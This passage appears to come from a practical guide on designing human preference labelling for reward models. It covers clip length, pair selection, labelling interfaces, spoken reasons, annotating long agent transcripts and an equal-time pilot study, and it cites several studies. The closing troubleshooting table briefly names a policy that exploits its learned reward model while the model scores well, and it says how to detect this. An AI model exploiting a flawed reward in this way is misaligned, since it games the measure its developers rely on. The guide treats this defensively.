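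Choosing between clips and episodes is harder. Even if all 150 episode answers were correct, they would carry at most 150 bits. The 4,500 clip answers could carry more than that unless about 39% or more were wrong. But this count ignores what the answers are about. Thousands of clips may repeat the same few lessons, and none can show that a neatly folded shirt ended up in the wrong cupboard. The count also depends on how the episodes are shown. Playing the two episodes side by side would double the episode answers to 300, and also playing them at double speed would raise that to 600 if people could still follow.

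### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, measured how people's errors depend on the similarity of two clips. The researchers themselves labelled pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, with 60 pairs for each size of gap between the true returns. Their answers matched the true ranking less often as the gap shrank. People new to the tasks would probably have made more mistakes.

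This is a problem for a common way of needing fewer labels, which is to train several reward models and ask people about the pairs on which the models disagree most. Mu and colleagues show that if every model's estimates have the same amount of random error, disagreement is highest when the true returns are close. The method therefore tends to choose the pairs that people find hardest to compare.

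Their solution has two parts. The robot first learns a range of distinct behaviours without any labels. The system then scores each possible pair by

$$(1+\text{difference in estimated return})\times(1+\text{disagreement})$$

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They tested this with a simulated judge that answered at random when two trajectories had similar returns. For a running cheetah robot, the share of pairs that the judge could tell apart rose from 33% to 48%, and for a two-legged runner from 24% to 46%. For a four-legged runner it rose only from 25% to 29%.

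Other results favour close pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that language models learned more from pairs of answers with similar predicted scores. The judge was simulated, and the paper acknowledges that it counted every pair as taking the same effort, although some are harder to judge. The approach can also work with people. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected 100 comparisons from crowd workers for each way of choosing pairs. Choosing by disagreement instead of at random raised a hopping robot's score from 43 to 63 and a maze robot's from 47 to 64. Workers could call a pair equal, which may have reduced guessing. A sensible compromise is to choose pairs that the models are unsure about and leave out those that people can't tell apart.

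The time someone takes to answer is also informative. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses it to estimate how strong a preference is. A slow answer suggests that the two options are close, so the extra seconds spent on a difficult pair give the learner some information.

### Better instructions and a better screen

Instructions reduce errors with little effort. In a driving task, Yuan and colleagues gave crowd workers a written description, then added five examples that an expert had labelled and explained, and then filtered out unreliable work. Each addition improved accuracy, and with all three, agreement with experts reached 98%. Time spent on labels that a filter rejects still counts towards the fixed labelling time.

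Helping labellers during the task takes more time. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people to compare recordings of up to 8 seconds that showed a robot arm moving a can into a bin. Half saw two videos side by side. The others could also jump to key moments, such as a collision, and see when a recording was unusual, for example in its speed. This second group's system also showed varied pairs first and gave feedback on consistency. Each person judged 115 pairs, 10 of which were repeats.

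| | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Implied error rate | 12% | 6% |
| Information per minute, at most | 2.4 bits | 2.5 bits |

The last two rows are estimates that assume every answer was a choice between two options and errors on the repeats were independent. On those assumptions, the extra accuracy almost exactly offset the extra time. The better screen would be useful when recordings are scarce, but it wouldn't yield much more information from five hours of labelling. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because someone can miss the same collision twice.

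People were poor judges of their own reliability. The two groups reported similar confidence and mental effort, although they differed in consistency. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, Lyu and colleagues found that some changed their criteria partway through. One considered knocking over the can unacceptable until he saw that the robot could still pick it up. Another missed a small collision, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". In the main study, time per pair fell with practice, so an estimate based on the first few minutes would overstate how long a full session takes.

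### Asking people for reasons

Labels can also give more detail about the same amount of behaviour. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 36 people compare pictures of mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour and smell. One group only chose the better mushroom, a second also compared the two on every feature, and a third did both and described in words which features mattered.

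The system treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It can then swap that feature between the two mushrooms and assume the preference stays the same. If someone mentions only colour, swapping the other five features in every combination produces up to 31 extra comparisons. With both feature comparisons and reasons, the reward model needed fewer questions to become accurate, especially when only one or a few features mattered.

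Comparing every feature took significantly longer than just choosing, and people found it more frustrating. Adding reasons did not significantly increase time or frustration compared with just choosing, which is odd because the group that gave reasons had the most to do. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The participants had also learned exactly how to calculate each mushroom's score. Each choice stood alone, so there was no credit to divide among steps.

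Collecting reasons can take much longer when people have to explain their thinking in full. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot conversations in about 57 seconds each. Talking through their reasoning afterwards brought the total to about 6 minutes per conversation. Five hours would yield about 316 plain judgments or about 50 with spoken reasons, so the reasons would have to make each judgment roughly six times as useful to justify the extra time. Naming the features that mattered is a much smaller task.

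### Long agent transcripts

When AI agents work through dozens or hundreds of steps, annotators spend most of their time reading. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed errors that AI judges had flagged, which took about 20 minutes per transcript for one set of tasks and 30 for another that involved code. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers who also had an AI's assessment took 8 to 12 minutes per transcript from teams of industrial agents. Five hours would therefore cover 10 to 15 transcripts at the first study's pace and 25 to 37 at the second's.

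Chatbot answers are quicker to judge. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At the $16 an hour that Peng and colleagues paid, a transcript that takes 20 minutes to judge costs $5.33, or about $21 with an expert who charges four times as much.

Once someone has read a transcript, each further label takes only the time needed to decide on it. Ten step marks at 10 seconds each would add about 8% to a 20-minute reading. CH-Wang and colleagues also measured only a small increase in time for marking spans in chatbot answers. Adding fine labels to a long transcript therefore takes little extra time, provided that people can give them reliably.

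People can reliably judge whether an agent succeeded, but finding the cause of a failure is harder. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed in 89% to 99% of cases on whether agents had fully completed their tasks (kappa 0.77 to 0.88). For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step where each failure began. Pairs of students chose the same step 40.3% of the time and came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time.

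In that study, 38.1% of pairs differed by more than 20 steps, which is nearly two-thirds of all the disagreements. Asking which block of ten steps contained the cause would not have solved the problem, because the students were mostly pointing to different parts of the transcript.

Agreement also depends on the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each transcript. Their kappa was 0.91 on the τ²-Bench benchmark but 0.674 on longer coding tasks. The coding figure excludes the 24 transcripts, out of 110, on which no two annotators chose the same step, so agreement on the full set was lower.

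Having an AI model draft the labels can reduce the work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes fully manual labelling of its more than 63,000 steps as too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, and two people then checked each failed transcript in full. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Starting from the same draft may have raised that agreement, so a project that uses drafts should also have people label a sample without them.

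### Five questions, in order

1. *Can a program check the result?* If so, let it label the episodes, and spend human time on whatever the check misses, such as a right answer with faulty reasoning.
2. *Can a person judge a step without seeing what follows?* This is often possible for a line of algebra, which makes step labels a good option. If it isn't possible, use segments long enough to show the consequences.
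3. *Is the label binary or graded?* A thumbs up or down needs segments short enough that both answers occur regularly. In theory, a numerical total can cover a whole episode with little loss, but only if people can keep track of everything in it.
4. *How long is the episode?* If it takes a few seconds to watch or read, label all of it. If reading takes most of the time, collect several labels from each reading.
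5. *Which faults must the labels locate?* Ask people to mark a false sentence or a dropped shirt. A missing warning needs a score for the whole answer.

The order matters because answering an early question can make a later one unnecessary. For example, if a program can check everything that matters, nobody has to decide how long a clip should be.

For the laundry robot, suppose no program can recognise a neat fold and the owner can't judge a grip before seeing the lift. The owner wants to give a thumbs up or down, and a basket takes ten minutes. The best starting point is one label per shirt, with an occasional score for the whole basket in case the robot leaves a shirt behind. Some clips should end between the grip and the lift, so the labels can distinguish the grip from the lift.

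### A pilot with equal time

A small trial can test this choice before the project commits most of its budget. If the options are single shirts and whole baskets, each level gets two hours of labelling, including instructions, waiting and rejected labels, using recordings from the same policies. Half the labellers start with shirts and half with baskets, so that practice doesn't favour either level. About one item in ten appears twice to measure consistency, and some items go to two people to measure agreement.

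The project then trains a reward model on each set of labels. It should test both models on the same examples, such as whole baskets that experts have compared carefully. Comparing each model's accuracy on its own kind of label would be unfair, because one kind may be easier to predict.

The project also has to train policies with both reward models. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the resulting policy performed. Some rewards for a simulated four-legged robot matched closely but produced poor policies, while some policies for a humanoid robot came close to expert performance even though their rewards matched badly.

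Training results can vary by chance, so each level needs several runs. People who don't know which level produced each policy then compare episodes from the policies. If one level's true win rate is 60%, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Watching that many pairs of one-minute episodes, one after the other, takes nearly seven hours, more than the four hours of pilot labelling.

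Repeating the training with half of each set of labels also helps. A level that is behind but still improving quickly may do best with the full labelling time. The analysis by Assmus and colleagues predicts this kind of change, because the best clip length grows with the amount of behaviour the judge can watch.

Some problems show up during labelling, and others only after training:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
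|---|---|---|
| Many ties | The clips are too short or too similar | Longer clips, or pairs from different policies |
| Shorter clips take just as long to judge | Most of the time goes on grasping the scene | Longer clips, or consecutive questions about one episode |
| Almost every label is a thumbs up | The segments are too long for binary labels | Shorter segments, or comparisons |
| People agree about the episode but not the step | The cause is unclear, or there are several | A label for the whole, with step marks only where people agree |
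| People change their answers on repeated pairs | They are tired or have no settled criteria | Worked examples and shorter sessions |
| The reward model predicts preferences well, but the policy behaves badly | Credit falls on the wrong steps, or people judge by a different rule from the one the model assumes | Labels on the behaviour that the policy exploits |

Developers can miss the last problem if they look only at accuracy on recorded clips. Watching the episodes that the reward model scores highest is a quick way to find it.
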